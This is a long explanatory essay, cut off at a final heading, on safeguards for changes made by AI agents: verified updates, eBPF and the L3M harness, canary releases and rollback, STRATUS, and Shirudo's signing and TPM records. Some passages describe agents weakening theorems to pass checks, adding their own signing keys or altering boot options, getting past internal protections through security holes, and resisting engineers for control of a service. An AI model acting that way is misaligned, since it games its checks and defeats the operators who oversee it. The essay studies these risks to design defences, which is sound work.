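The approach needs a model of the program, a model of its environment (everything it interacts with), and a list of requirements, such as that the client must eventually display the data it requests. Each model is a diagram of states and the events that lead from one to another. An algorithm combines the models and finds which sequences of events leave the system in a state where the new version can take over and still meet the requirements. It then produces a small monitor that detects those sequences.

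In the earlier login example, where the new authentication service can't verify old tokens, the combined diagram has six states, and the switch is safe in four of them. The two unsafe states lie between the client getting a token and the service verifying it.

The service's recent events give the monitor enough information about the clients. When an operator requests the update, the monitor starts with no history and blocks the switch at first. If a verification then occurs, no token is outstanding, and the monitor allows the switch. If a client gets a new token instead, the monitor waits for the next verification. The monitor runs only during an update, so it adds no overhead the rest of the time.

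An and colleagues proved that the monitor never approves an unsafe switch, as long as the models are accurate. But it may miss safe moments, and sometimes it never approves the update, for example on a busy service with so many clients that at least one token is always outstanding. They demonstrated the method on small examples and left realistic ones to future work, so it's unclear how well it would work for a large system whose environment nobody has modelled in full.

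### Code that arrives with a proof

Unlike the update checks described so far, proof-carrying code is designed for cases where the code's author might be hostile. The computer scientist George Necula presented it in a 1997 paper of that name. The recipient of the code chooses a safety policy, for example that a program may only read memory within a certain table. A tool on the recipient's machine uses the policy and the code to produce a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The author must supply a proof of the formula with the code, and a small checker confirms the proof before the code runs.

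Suppose a program takes a number from a network packet and uses it to look up an entry in a table whose 16 entries are numbered 0 to 15. The formula requires the number to be between 0 and 15 whenever the program reaches the lookup, whatever the packet contains. The proof is easy if the program checks the number first and stops if it is 16 or more. If someone removes that check after writing the proof, the receiving machine produces a different formula, which the old proof doesn't prove. The machine can verify a proof without information about who wrote the program or how they found the proof.

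Linux uses a related idea on a large scale in eBPF, a facility that runs small programs inside the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record what other software is doing. Before a program can run, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyzes it, instead of requiring a proof from the programmer. The verifier follows the paths the program could take and tracks what each register (a small storage slot in the processor) might contain.

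In the table example, the verifier would start with a range of 0 to 255 for the one-byte number and reject the lookup. If the author adds the comparison with 16, the verifier can narrow the range to 0 to 15 on the path that leads to the lookup, and it accepts the program. It also rejects programs that use a value before setting it, follow a pointer that may be empty, or pass the wrong kind of argument to one of the kernel's helper functions. The program must finish, so the verifier rejects loops that it can't show will end. It also rejects programs that are too complicated for it to analyse, so authors sometimes have to rewrite a safe program until the verifier accepts it.

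The verifier doesn't check whether a program does what its author intended. A network filter that discards every packet can pass, although it would cut the machine off from the network. A filter meant to block an attack could also pass even if it checks the wrong part of the packet.

The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier can also accept unsafe programs by mistake. In 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul exploited an error in how it tracked the ranges of 32-bit numbers, and took control of an Ubuntu machine with a program it should have rejected. The argument for trusting code from unknown authors depends on the checker being correct, and the verifier is larger and more complicated than the small checker that proof-carrying code calls for.

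Both methods also check the new code but not the conversion of existing records or the timing of the switch, which account for most of the difficulty of a live update. This omission matters less for eBPF, because its programs usually keep their data in separate tables and run alongside the kernel's existing functions.

### L3M's three checks on an agent's programs

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Amazon, applied this idea in *L3M* to agents that extend their own tools. L3M is a harness, the software that carries out a model's requests. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to state theorems and check their proofs. They assume that an attacker may have taken over the model completely, through a web page or file it has read, and examine what the model could then do.

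Each agent has a grant that lists what the agent may do, such as changing files in one directory or contacting certain websites. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant. Any operation that reads a file or contacts a website needs the matching token, and only code in the module that defines a token can create one.

An agent that keeps repeating the same steps can write them as a small Lean program, which becomes a new tool the next time the agent starts. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of a program that collects the unfinished items marked in a directory of source code. The program has to pass three checks:

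- **The seal.** The file must contain a single expression made only from permitted parts. It can't include unsafe code, forged tokens, extra axioms or a placeholder for a missing proof. L3M checks the file's overall form before Lean processes it fully, because that processing can itself run code.
- **The type.** The program must list the kinds of effect it uses, and Lean's type checker rejects any that are missing from the list. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access doesn't compile.
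- **The surface.** The declared effects must be among those that L3M allows for such programs, and the agent must already hold tokens that cover them.

A program that passes can therefore do only what the agent was already allowed to do. People can also see from its type what kinds of effect it may have, without reading the rest of the code. The checks are much simpler than those for a live patch, partly because the program is an addition that loads when the agent starts, so it doesn't replace a running function or convert existing records.

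Eisenach and colleagues proved that an accepted program contains none of the forbidden kinds of syntax and that everything it names directly is on the permitted list. They acknowledge that they haven't proved that all the checks together would contain a malicious program, and they rely on argument and tests for that. The part that checks an agent's program may be small, but an operator also has to trust Lean's kernel and compiler, six small files of C code, the Linux kernel and several other programs.

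### What the restrictions cost

Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent a computer and an instruction, then tests the result. Claude Opus 5 made three attempts at each task with different harnesses and tools. One comparison used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with all its permission checks turned off.

| Setup | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts |
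|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell, with agent-written programs | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written programs | 24.3% |

A shell lets an agent run almost any command. Without one, every tool the agent had was either reversible or limited in advance by a token, and the agent solved about two thirds as many tasks as it did with one. That is a large loss, though perhaps acceptable to an operator whose main concern is safety. The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell has more to do with the harness, which Eisenach and colleagues hadn't yet tuned.

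The programs that agents wrote for themselves raised the score only from 24.3% to 27.0%, a difference of one task out of 37. Eisenach and colleagues hadn't adjusted the instructions to encourage agents to write programs, so the result doesn't show how useful such programs could be.

In other runs, the agent had a shell, but a second, cheaper model reviewed each command. This increased model calls by roughly 85% and tokens (the units of text that models process) by 50%, with no clear effect on success. The two models failed to agree on 2.4% of the reviewed commands. L3M would normally refer these cases to a person.

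None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could get past the checks. Eisenach and colleagues relied on the theorems to rule that out, and used the benchmark to measure the drawbacks of the restrictions.

### Who writes the specification

The main objection to requiring proof is that someone has to decide what to prove, and may leave out what matters. Hayden and colleagues wrote three to five specifications for each Redis update, covering a few of its commands. An update could satisfy all of them and still break another command or use far too much memory. Oracle's graphics fix, which would have changed nothing on a running machine, would pass any check for unsafe behaviour alone. To catch the problem, someone would have to specify that the update closes the security hole on a machine where the driver has already loaded, and a person who thought of that would probably have noticed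 the problem anyway.

Defenders of proof can reply that proving only some properties of a program is still useful. An operator can write one rule that an agent's programs may only write to a certain directory, and apply it to every program without knowing what each one is for. If a program that tidies log files can only write to the log directory, no bug in it can damage the customer database, even a bug the operator didn't foresee. A complete specification of good tidying would be much harder to write and would add little protection for the database.

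This reply seems right for additions with narrow permissions, such as eBPF programs and L3M's tools. It is weaker for changes to existing functions. The session server's counting function has to write to session records, so limiting its effects won't prevent it from writing the wrong number there. A kernel live patch is even harder to confine, because the replacement function normally runs with all the kernel's powers. Eisenach and colleagues accept a similar limit in L3M, where an agent controlled by an attacker can still do damage with the permissions it has been granted, and there is no theorem that a patch is correct.

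An agent might also change the specification. In L3M, a change that breaks a central theorem doesn't compile, but it can compile if it also rewrites the theorem. An agent rewarded for passing the checks could weaken a theorem or add a convenient assumption to its proof. Eisenach and colleagues recommend that someone other than the agent control the specification, and that the checks include the assumptions each proof uses. The operator then has to read any proposed change to the specification, but may not need to read every patch. This saves work only if the specification changes much less often than the code. Fixes that preserve existing behaviour may not need a new specification, but a new feature like the session server's quota does, and that specification must first cover what should happen to users who are already over the limit.

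## The view that testing, gradual release and rollback are enough

Many engineers who run large online services don't try to prove that a change is safe. A proof covers only what someone has modelled, and nobody can model all the traffic, hardware and neighbouring programs that a change will meet in production (the live system that users depend on). These engineers test each change but expect some faulty ones to get past every check, so they release each change to a few users first and undo it quickly if something goes wrong.

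The harm a fault does depends on how many people it affects and for how long. A faulty change that reaches 1% of users for ten minutes does about one three-thousandth of the harm it would do if it reached everyone for five hours. An operator can reduce harm this way without knowing what the fault will be, which is an advantage over proof.

The argument gets stronger as agents make more of the changes. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) cites the hosting company Vercel's statement that agents triggered more than half of its six million daily deployments in June 2026, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these deployments are previews that ordinary users never see, but people clearly can't read every change.

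### Testing and gradual release

Replaying recorded traffic can test a change without risking users. In *SafeLink-Agent* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent repairs the software that chooses the picture quality of video streamed over Starlink, a satellite internet service. The agent proposes a patch, and a separate program tests it on two sets of recorded sessions. The patch has to reduce severe stalls in the sessions where the old version failed, without making the older, successful sessions noticeably worse. For one controller, the share of sessions with severe stalls fell from 2.60% to 0.40%. The agent's reasoning doesn't have to be sound as long as the replay catches its mistakes, but a replay only covers recorded conditions.

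In a canary release, the operator tries the change on a small share of machines or users with real traffic, watches for faults, and then widens the release in stages. According to paddo, Amazon starts with one machine, then a small region, then larger ones, and takes most of a week to reach everywhere. Vercel moves through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Netflix compares the new version with the old one statistically, so it doesn't rely on someone watching a dashboard.

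An operator can also set releases to roll back automatically when a health signal, such as the error rate, worsens. The payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in one year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases because they failed their checks, while its reliability stayed above 99.999%. Stripe hasn't said how many of the 1,100 were false alarms. Even if most were, a release process that can reject 18% of its releases can tolerate mistakes by an agent.

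Suppose an operator has 1,000 of the session servers described earlier and gives ten of them the update that sets every quota to zero. Those ten refuse far more transfers than the other 990. A script that compares the two groups could withdraw the update within minutes, even though nobody had written a specification for quotas.

Feature flags allow finer control. The program contains both the old and the new behaviour, and checks the flag's value to decide which to use. The value can depend on the user, so that the same 5% of people get the new behaviour each time. Turning the flag off takes effect without another deployment. But someone has to build the flag beforehand, because adding one during an outage requires the deployment that the operator wants to avoid. Turning the flag off also can't undo everything that happened while it was on, such as sending an email.

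An agent can help with a rollback without the authority to carry it out. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes using its model Claude as the first responder when the company's system for building and testing code fails. In one incident, some tests had disappeared. Claude traced this to a feature flag that had been turned on that morning and advised that it was safe to revert. An engineer asked a colleague to revert it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

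### How many faults a canary finds

If a fault affects a fraction p of requests, and the canary handles n requests, the chance that none of them fails is:

```
chance of missing the fault = (1 - p)^n
```

This assumes that each request has the same, independent chance of failing.

| The fault affects | Requests in the canary | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 1,000 | 5,000 | about 0.7% |
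| 1 request in 1,000,000 | 5,000 | about 99.5% |
| 1 request in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | about 5% |

A short canary is very good at finding common faults but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them to the canary. The canary takes 50 seconds to handle 5,000 requests, but more than eight hours to handle three million. If the operator releases the change to everyone after 50 seconds, a one-in-a-million fault will affect one request every 100 seconds on average, or about 860 a day.

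Seeing a failure may not be enough either, because most services have some failures anyway. Suppose one request in 10,000 normally fails. Among three million requests, the operator would expect about 300 ordinary failures, with a standard deviation of about 17, and the new fault would add three. The extra failures would equal two standard deviations only after the canary had handled about 400 million requests, which would take 46 days at 100 a second. An operator can detect the fault sooner by looking for new kinds of error as well as the total, but only if the fault produces a recognisable error.

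Leaving the canary running for a week doesn't help detect faults in the switch itself. The deadlock in the session server, for example, can only happen while a server is moving from old code to new. If one switch in 1,000 causes a deadlock, there is a 99% chance that a canary of ten servers will switch without one. Across 10,000 servers, the operator should expect about ten deadlocks. Updating the servers in stages still helps, because the first deadlock will probably happen well before the last server switches.

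### The Microsoft 365 outage

The calculation also assumes that conditions during the canary resemble later ones. In July 2026 Microsoft updated the gateway servers that carry traffic to Microsoft 365, its package of email and office services. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months before it caused a major outage. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarises Microsoft's final report, the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day.

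Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, describes the fault as lock contention, in which many threads try to acquire the same lock at once. Under heavy load, this used up the servers' memory and processing power. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on weaker machines. Testing on weaker machines is reasonable for most faults, because they usually run out of capacity first.

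In its final report, Microsoft (2026) identified three conditions that together triggered the fault. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the meeting service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considered this combination within normal operating limits. A canary in July would probably have missed the fault, however many requests it handled, unless it had put powerful servers under a similar load.

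Rollback also failed at first. According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026), engineers rolled back recent updates, but the faulty one was months old. Waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers that came back, and they failed again. Engineers began deploying a fix about 15 hours after recognising the problem. Undoing the change did work, but engineers first had to identify it and then write a new update that returned the faulty code path to its earlier behaviour.

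Automatic recovery made the outage worse. When a gateway stopped responding, the system moved its traffic to servers that seemed healthy, and the extra load triggered the same fault there. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) reports that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. He thinks this makes the outage more worrying, because an experienced company using established methods missed the bug before agents had multiplied the number of changes. He concedes that he can't point to an outage known to have come from AI-written code.

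Defenders of gradual release can reply that a proof would probably have missed the bug too, unless someone had specified how the gateways should perform under heavy load on many-core machines. This seems right, but it doesn't make gradual release sufficient. An operator could also test on the most powerful hardware in use, increase the load until something fails, and keep a working off switch for each risky change for months after its release.

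Other outages show that the release process needs to cover more than code. paddo describes a failure at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, in which a change to database permissions produced an oversized file that crashed the software reading it. In another failure, at Microsoft's Azure cloud in October 2025, valid settings passed through two versions of the control system and triggered a dormant bug. Azure had a staged release and a saved copy of working settings, but no test that ran both versions together. If an operator releases an agent's code to a few machines first but sends its configuration changes to every machine at once, the staged release doesn't cover a common source of trouble.

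### Keeping a fallback ready

A canary release exposes some users to every fault it reveals. Several older research systems were designed to contain a bad change within one machine before it could do lasting harm.

VINO was an experimental operating system that Margo Seltzer and colleagues at Harvard described in 1996. It let applications add their own code to the kernel, for example to choose which data to keep in memory. VINO ran each extension inside a transaction, a group of actions that either all take effect or none do. The extension could change the kernel's data only through functions that recorded how to undo each change. If an extension held a lock for too long or used too many resources, the kernel stopped it, undid its changes in reverse order, released its locks and went back to the standard code.

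eBPF takes the other approach, rejecting programs that it can't show to be safe before they run. VINO could accept code that nobody had analysed fully, because it could clean up afterwards. Its timeout on locks would end the session server's deadlock. It wouldn't notice the misread quota, though, because adding 4,000 to the wrong field takes no longer than adding it to the right one.

Mvedsua, which Luís Pina and colleagues presented in 2019, builds on the live-update system Kitsune. It works in four steps:

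1. It copies the running program and updates the copy, while the original continues to serve clients.
2. It gives both versions the same requests and compares what they do. If the new version crashes or behaves differently in a way the programmer didn't expect, Mvedsua discards it, and the clients notice nothing.
3. If the versions agree for long enough, the new one starts to answer the clients and the old one follows along as a fallback.
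4. The operator eventually retires the old version.

This tests the change on all of a server's requests, and the state transformer on the server's actual data, without letting clients see the first wrong answers. But running two versions takes extra memory and processing power, and the programmer has to list the expected differences between them. With the session server's new quota, the new version should refuse some transfers that the old one accepts. To expose the zero-quota error, the programmer's rule must allow refusals only for users who are really over their quota, because a rule allowing any refusal would hide it. Mvedsua therefore needs some specification, although usually a much smaller one than a full proof would need.

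Some changes affect software that controls physical machines, where restoring the old code can't undo a physical crash. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture addresses this by pairing a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have checked thoroughly. A monitor tracks whether the simple controller could still recover from the current situation, and gives it control before recovery becomes impossible.

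For a pole balanced on a moving cart, engineers can work out the combinations of angle and speed from which the simple controller can bring the pole upright again. The complex controller may take any action within that range, even if an agent has just rewritten it badly. When the pole is about to leave the range, the simple controller takes over. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used control rules from the older 747.

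Simplex needs proof too, but only for the parts that rarely change: the simple controller, the monitor and the calculation of the recoverable range. This seems very well suited to agents that frequently revise a controller. It is harder to apply to a database or an email service, where nobody has an equation for the recoverable range and a simple fallback may have to use records that the complex version has already corrupted.

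### Repairing by trial and undo

A system that can try changes safely can also search for a repair. *Automatically patching errors in deployed software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, an early example that predates language models. It was designed to repair Windows programs without their source code or human help. ClearView first monitored a program running normally and learned rules that always held, for example that a certain number was never negative. When an error occurred, it looked for broken rules and generated patches to enforce them, perhaps by setting the negative number to zero or leaving the function early. It then tried the patches in the running program and kept the one that worked best.

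A red team attacked an application protected by ClearView with ten exploits. For seven of them, ClearView produced a patch that let the application survive the attack and continue processing input. The red team also tried to make ClearView apply a harmful patch, but ClearView discarded both the harmful and the ineffective patches. However, a patch that keeps a program running isn't necessarily a correct repair. For example, setting a number to zero may prevent a crash but give the user a wrong answer, which ClearView's checks might not detect.

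Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied a similar idea to AI agents that repair cloud services. One agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it, and a third carries out a repair. STRATUS gives the state of the service a severity score:

```
severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service guarantees + w3 × unhealthy machines
```

The weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive numbers, and a total crash counts as infinitely severe. Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. The agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS measures the severity again. If the severity has not increased, the changes stay. Otherwise, a separate undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression.

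Suppose the severity starts at 15. A repair that shuts down a service, patches it and restarts it might temporarily raise the severity to 22 but leave it at 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. If the patch is bad and the severity ends at 30, STRATUS undoes the whole repair, which returns the severity to 15. Chen and colleagues proved that, between repairs, the severity never exceeds its starting value.

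The proof assumes that only one agent changes the service at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. To support the second assumption, STRATUS allows only actions it can reverse. It refuses destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

On 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a test environment with simulated cloud failures, STRATUS solved nine using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best of the other agents solved six. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what difference they made:

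| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved out of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Further attempts without undoing the last | 3 |
| Further attempts, each after an undo | 9 |

This is the best evidence here that rollback makes an agent more effective as well as safer. Failed repairs left the service in a worse state, and later attempts that started from that state rarely succeeded. The sample is small. Newer models would presumably get more repairs right the first time, but they would still benefit from a clean start after a failure.

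A second benchmark, ITBench, gives weaker support. STRATUS solved nine of its 18 problems, but in eight problems it relied on restarting the failing component, which cleared the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that this might not work on real faults that survive a restart, such as a bad configuration file. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found that evidence for safeguards like STRATUS's rollback came mainly from code repositories and test environments.

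The no-regression rule also doesn't cover some harm. Users experience a severity of 30 until the undo finishes. The score includes only what the operator's monitoring counts. If the session server treats "over quota" as a normal reply, setting every quota to zero raises no alert, and STRATUS would keep the change. Chen and colleagues accept that a perfect undo isn't practical for every change in a complex system, especially changes that involve an application's own data or outside services.

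### Agents as first responders

Tane's proposal that agents should respond to incidents first, and call an engineer only when they get stuck, depends on safeguards of this kind. He argues that teams set their alert thresholds high because waking an engineer is disruptive. Calling an agent is much less disruptive, so a team could have it investigate much smaller signs, such as a 3% rise in response times. The agent would examine several explanations at once, then run an automated fix or write a code change for an engineer to approve, with the evidence attached. He suggests starting more cautiously, by giving an agent read-only access for one noisy alert and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

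Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replied that agents will probably fix many incidents, but he worries about those they can't fix. An agent may not recognise that it is stuck, and may try several repairs that make things worse before people get involved. Those people will then have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agent, and everything the agent has done since. He imagines them struggling against agents that are still trying to help.

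Hochstein also expects agents to fail in unfamiliar ways. He cites an OpenAI talk about agents that, while pursuing their tasks, got past internal protections through previously unknown security holes. Engineers normally rely on their colleagues being predictable, and a colleague who did this would seem unreasonable. He thinks more capable models may be harder to predict.

The Microsoft outage and the STRATUS experiments both support part of his argument. In the outage, automation far simpler than an agent spread the failure from server to server, and in the experiments, the first repair failed on 11 of 13 problems. But the experiments also suggest a partial answer, which is to make the agent undo each failed attempt. The engineer it eventually calls will then find the service roughly as the agent found it, along with a record of what didn't work. This wouldn't help if the agent had got around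 the limits on its actions, or if its repairs had done damage that the monitoring missed.

Many operators have been reluctant to rely on recovery alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey and interviews with people who build and run agents, found that teams coped with unreliability by limiting what their agents could do on their own. An operator who gives an agent more freedom should at least cap the number of repairs it can attempt. The person on call also needs to be able to remove the agent's write access immediately, without going through the agent, or they may have to compete with it for control of the service.

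## The view that an accountable person must authorise each change

Suppose an agent adds the quota to the session server without error. It proves that the records convert correctly, releases the change in stages and keeps the old version ready to restore. Customers who paid for unlimited transfers now have a limit that nobody at the company decided to impose. Their complaint is that the agent had no right to make the change, and a better proof or a faster rollback wouldn't address it.

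On this view, someone with the authority to refuse a change must approve it before it takes effect and answer for it afterwards. A company can discipline an engineer and a court can order a company to pay damages, but these penalties have little effect on an AI agent. If no person approved the change, the operator may blame the agent's supplier while the supplier blames the operator's instructions, and customers may get no compensation from either.

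There is also a practical argument that many changes involve a trade-off no test can settle. For example, an agent may be able to close a security hole only by disabling a feature that a few customers rely on. Testing can show how many customers would lose the feature, but somebody has to decide whether protecting everyone else is worth that loss.

Approval for one change doesn't extend to a slightly different one, so the operator needs a way to tie each approval to an exact piece of code and block all other code. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, which is designed to do this for code that agents write.

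### From an agent's code to a running kernel

Shirudo puts temporary protections, called shields, on a running Linux machine while its operator prepares a proper patch. Borkmann and Fastabend (2026), in *shirudo*, the abstract of a conference talk, describe the natural author of such a patch as an agent working closely with the operator. The process has five steps:

1. An agent studies a vulnerability and writes a small program, usually in eBPF, that blocks the behaviour an attack depends on.
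2. The team tests the shield against the attack and against legitimate traffic.
3. An operator approves the shield, signs it with a private key and publishes it to a registry, which is an online store of software packages.
4. The target machines fetch the package. They have no open port through which anyone could push one to them.
5. Each machine checks the signature and loads the shield, and a security chip records the event.

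The kernel doesn't normally require signatures. Shirudo adds a security module, a part of the kernel that can block operations, and starts it early in the boot process. From then on, the kernel accepts eBPF programs only through a signed loader, even from an administrator. This matters because agents that repair servers often have administrator rights.

An agent with those rights might try to add its own key to the kernel's list of trusted keys. In their slides for the same talk, Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki explain that the kernel prevents this by keeping the list empty and sealed by default. To add a key, the operator has to set a special boot option, and the start-up software then adds the key and seals the list again. An agent that could change the boot options and restart the machine might still get round this, so the operator has to protect the boot options too.

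Shirudo also has a staging mode, which uses a separate key. An operator could give an agent the staging key, so that it can load and revise shields freely on test machines, and withhold the production key.

Shirudo's lack of a policy language makes informed approval harder. Shirudo is a rewrite of Tetragon, an earlier security tool in which people wrote rules in such a language. Isovalent, the part of Cisco that developed both, dropped the policy language because it limited what agents could do and because agents are good at writing code directly. A rule in a policy language can be short and use terms an administrator knows, but an approver now has to judge a program that works with the kernel's internal functions. Most approvers will probably rely on the test results, and in Shirudo's planned workflow the agent also generates the test cases.

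### The Elasticsearch test

OpenAI announced Shirudo with a controlled test involving Java4Shell, a recently discovered vulnerability in OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a shield that added an input check to Java's decoder for Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. The team attached the shield to a running copy of Elasticsearch, a search program written in Java, and then tried the exploit. The shield rejected the malicious input and Elasticsearch kept running.

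Zorz (2026) points out in *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo* that the people who built the tool also ran the test and set its conditions. The test shows that an agent can write a working shield for a real vulnerability, but one blocked attempt on one program is weak evidence about how often agents will succeed or how often their shields will reject legitimate requests.

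Accounts also differ on whether Java shields need a restart. Zorz and Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026) both describe Codex's shield as attached to a running process. But Bisi (2026) writes in *Shirudo* that the Java virtual machine (the program that runs Java code) loads such shields when it starts. Both accounts could be right, because Java can load such code either at start-up or into a process that is already running. The test seems to have used a running process, while the Java shields that Shirudo packages and distributes may load at start-up. Operators should find out which applies before an emergency, because a shield that loads only at start-up requires the restart that Shirudo is meant to avoid.

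Bisi adds that software outside the kernel verifies the Java shields. The Elasticsearch test therefore probably didn't exercise the kernel's signature check or the eBPF verifier, two of Shirudo's main protections.

Shirudo's system requirements will also limit who can use it soon. A production machine needs a kernel with the project's own patches and a TPM 2.0, the security chip that keeps the record. Installing that kernel normally takes a restart, so an operator has to prepare each machine well before it first needs an urgent shield. Frontier's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo to Govern the Patch Gap at Runtime* (2026) describes it as pre-release software, and LeMagIT's *Shirudo* (2026) objects that these stopgaps still have to face real-world conditions. Bisi, who likes its general direction, had tried it only in a training lab.

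### What the approver has to decide

A larger experiment shows why the developers want a person to make the final decision. Fastabend and colleagues had language models write detectors for 489 severe, reproducible Linux vulnerabilities. The detectors report attempted attacks but don't stop them.

| Outcome | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The detector loaded, passed a health check and passed the test with the reproduced attack | 317 |
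| The test machine lacked the kernel module involved | 89 |
| The eBPF verifier rejected the detector | 34 |
| The function to watch was inlined or missing | 22 |
| The model couldn't find the relevant source code | 20 |
| The kernel refused to attach the detector | 7 |

The detectors worked for 65% of the vulnerabilities. Many of the failures came from missing modules, which may not indicate a weakness in the models. But the developers had verified only 30 mitigations, about 6% of the total, and left open how many of the other detectors could become mitigations.

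A mitigation is harder to write than a detector because it has to stop the attack at a point where the kernel can safely refuse a request, which may be far from the fault. A detector can spot an attack on CopyFail, a kernel vulnerability from May 2026, deep inside the kernel. The mitigation instead blocks programs from creating a socket (an endpoint for communication), which also stops any legitimate program that needs one. Fastabend and colleagues found that mitigations often had to be broadened in this way, with increasingly aggressive side effects, and concluded that deciding whether one was worthwhile required human judgement.

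The operator can at least measure the side effects first. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Cisco and OpenAI test Shirudo, an AI-assisted shield for Linux* (2026) describes how operators can observe what a shield would do to an application before it blocks anything. Suppose that during a day of observation, a shield would have refused 40 of a service's two million requests, 38 of them from one hospital's old booking software. The operator could cut off the hospital, leave everyone exposed until the patch is ready, or phone the hospital. Phoning may be the best option, but a test of the shield wouldn't reveal it.

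Critics can reply that a named approver often adds blame without adding safety. A tired engineer who clicks "approve" on code they can't follow will be held responsible for a fault they had no real chance of finding. Approval can still be useful, though, because an approver who can't judge the code can judge which services the change touches, who loses access and how long the change stays in place. An operator should hold the approver responsible for those decisions and someone else responsible for the tests.

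### What a signature proves

A digital signature ties an approval to an exact version of the code. The signer uses a hash function to turn the code into a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the code changes. The signer combines this number with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the code and was made with the private key. If an agent changes one comparison in a shield after the operator has signed it, the check fails.

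Oracle demonstrated that a signature check has little to do with the quality of the code. Its engineers signed the same small eBPF program with two keys, only one of which the kernel trusted. The kernel loaded the copy signed with the trusted key and refused the other. Singh similarly writes in *BPF Signing* that the reasons for signing are to establish who built a program, protect its integrity and enforce policies based on who signed it.

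The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* page states that a valid signature establishes "origin and integrity, not safety". A signed program still needs the usual privileges and has to pass the verifier. When an agent is involved, even the evidence of origin is limited, because the signature on a shield shows that someone used the operator's key, but not whether a person or an agent wrote the code, or whether anyone read it.

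It is also surprisingly hard to sign the right thing. The kernel's loading software rewrites an eBPF program for each machine, for example by filling in where a field sits in that kernel's records. The instructions that finally run therefore differ from those the developer built, and a signature on the original wouldn't match them. Linux solves this with a small loader program whose own instructions are the same on every machine. The operator signs the loader together with the data it will use:

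```
signature = sign(loader instructions + shield code and settings)
```

The kernel checks this signature and then runs the loader, which adapts the shield to the machine. To prevent anyone from swapping the data after the check, the kernel requires the data to be frozen beforehand and lets only that loader use it. The operator has therefore approved the shield and the procedure for adapting it, but not the exact instructions each kernel will run.

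The signature doesn't yet cover attaching or removing a shield, though Fastabend and colleagues list this as future work. Currently, the signed loader loads a shield and then hands it to an ordinary program, which attaches it to a place in the kernel. For now, Shirudo labels its files and active shields, and its security module stops other programs from touching them.

Where a shield attaches can matter as much as its code. Some shields attach partway through a function, a set number of bytes from its start. In a kernel built slightly differently, that position may hold an unrelated instruction. Shirudo therefore publishes a list of operations alongside the shields, which specifies the machines each shield is for, down to the exact build if necessary. Each new operation gets a higher number, so a machine can detect whether it has missed one, including one that deletes a shield.

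A signature isn't evidence of authorisation if someone has stolen the signing key. The Linux kernel documentation's *Hornet* page, which describes another security module for checking eBPF signatures, lists key theft and attacks after a program has loaded among the threats the module doesn't protect against. An agent doesn't need to steal the key if the operator's build system signs whatever the agent submits. The signature would then be valid even though nobody had consented to the change, so signing should require a person to do something the agent can't, such as touch a hardware key.

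### A record of every load and removal

For someone to answer for a change, there has to be a reliable record of it. An ordinary log is a poor record, because an attacker or a badly behaved agent with administrator rights could edit it. Shirudo also uses the TPM, a chip with registers that software can add to but can't set to a value of its choice. For each event, the chip combines the register's old value with a description of the event:

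```
new value = hash(old value + event)
```

Suppose a machine loads shield A, loads shield B and then removes A. The final value in the chip depends on all three events and their order. If someone also loads shield C and then deletes its entry from the log, replaying the log will give a different value from the one in the chip. The chip can sign its value, so the operator can check the value on another machine without trusting the software on the target.

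Shirudo makes the same comparison before each operation. If the log and the chip don't match, it refuses the operation and treats the machine as tainted. This is sensible, but a machine with a damaged log can't receive an urgent shield until somebody has dealt with it.

The record shows which code a machine loaded and when, relative to other events. It doesn't show what the code did afterwards, and it may not show who approved it. The kernel records which keyring (a collection of trusted keys) validated a signature, but not which key matched. If five engineers have keys in the same keyring, or share one key, the operator needs a separate record of who approved each shield and what evidence they saw.

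Failed attempts to load code can also go unrecorded. The Linux kernel documentation gives a sample policy that logs each decision to accept or refuse an eBPF program. The policy logs unsigned programs but not programs with invalid signatures, because the kernel rejects those before they reach it. An operator who wants to know whether an agent has tried to load altered code needs to log those failures elsewhere.

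### Whether operator, owner or user must agree

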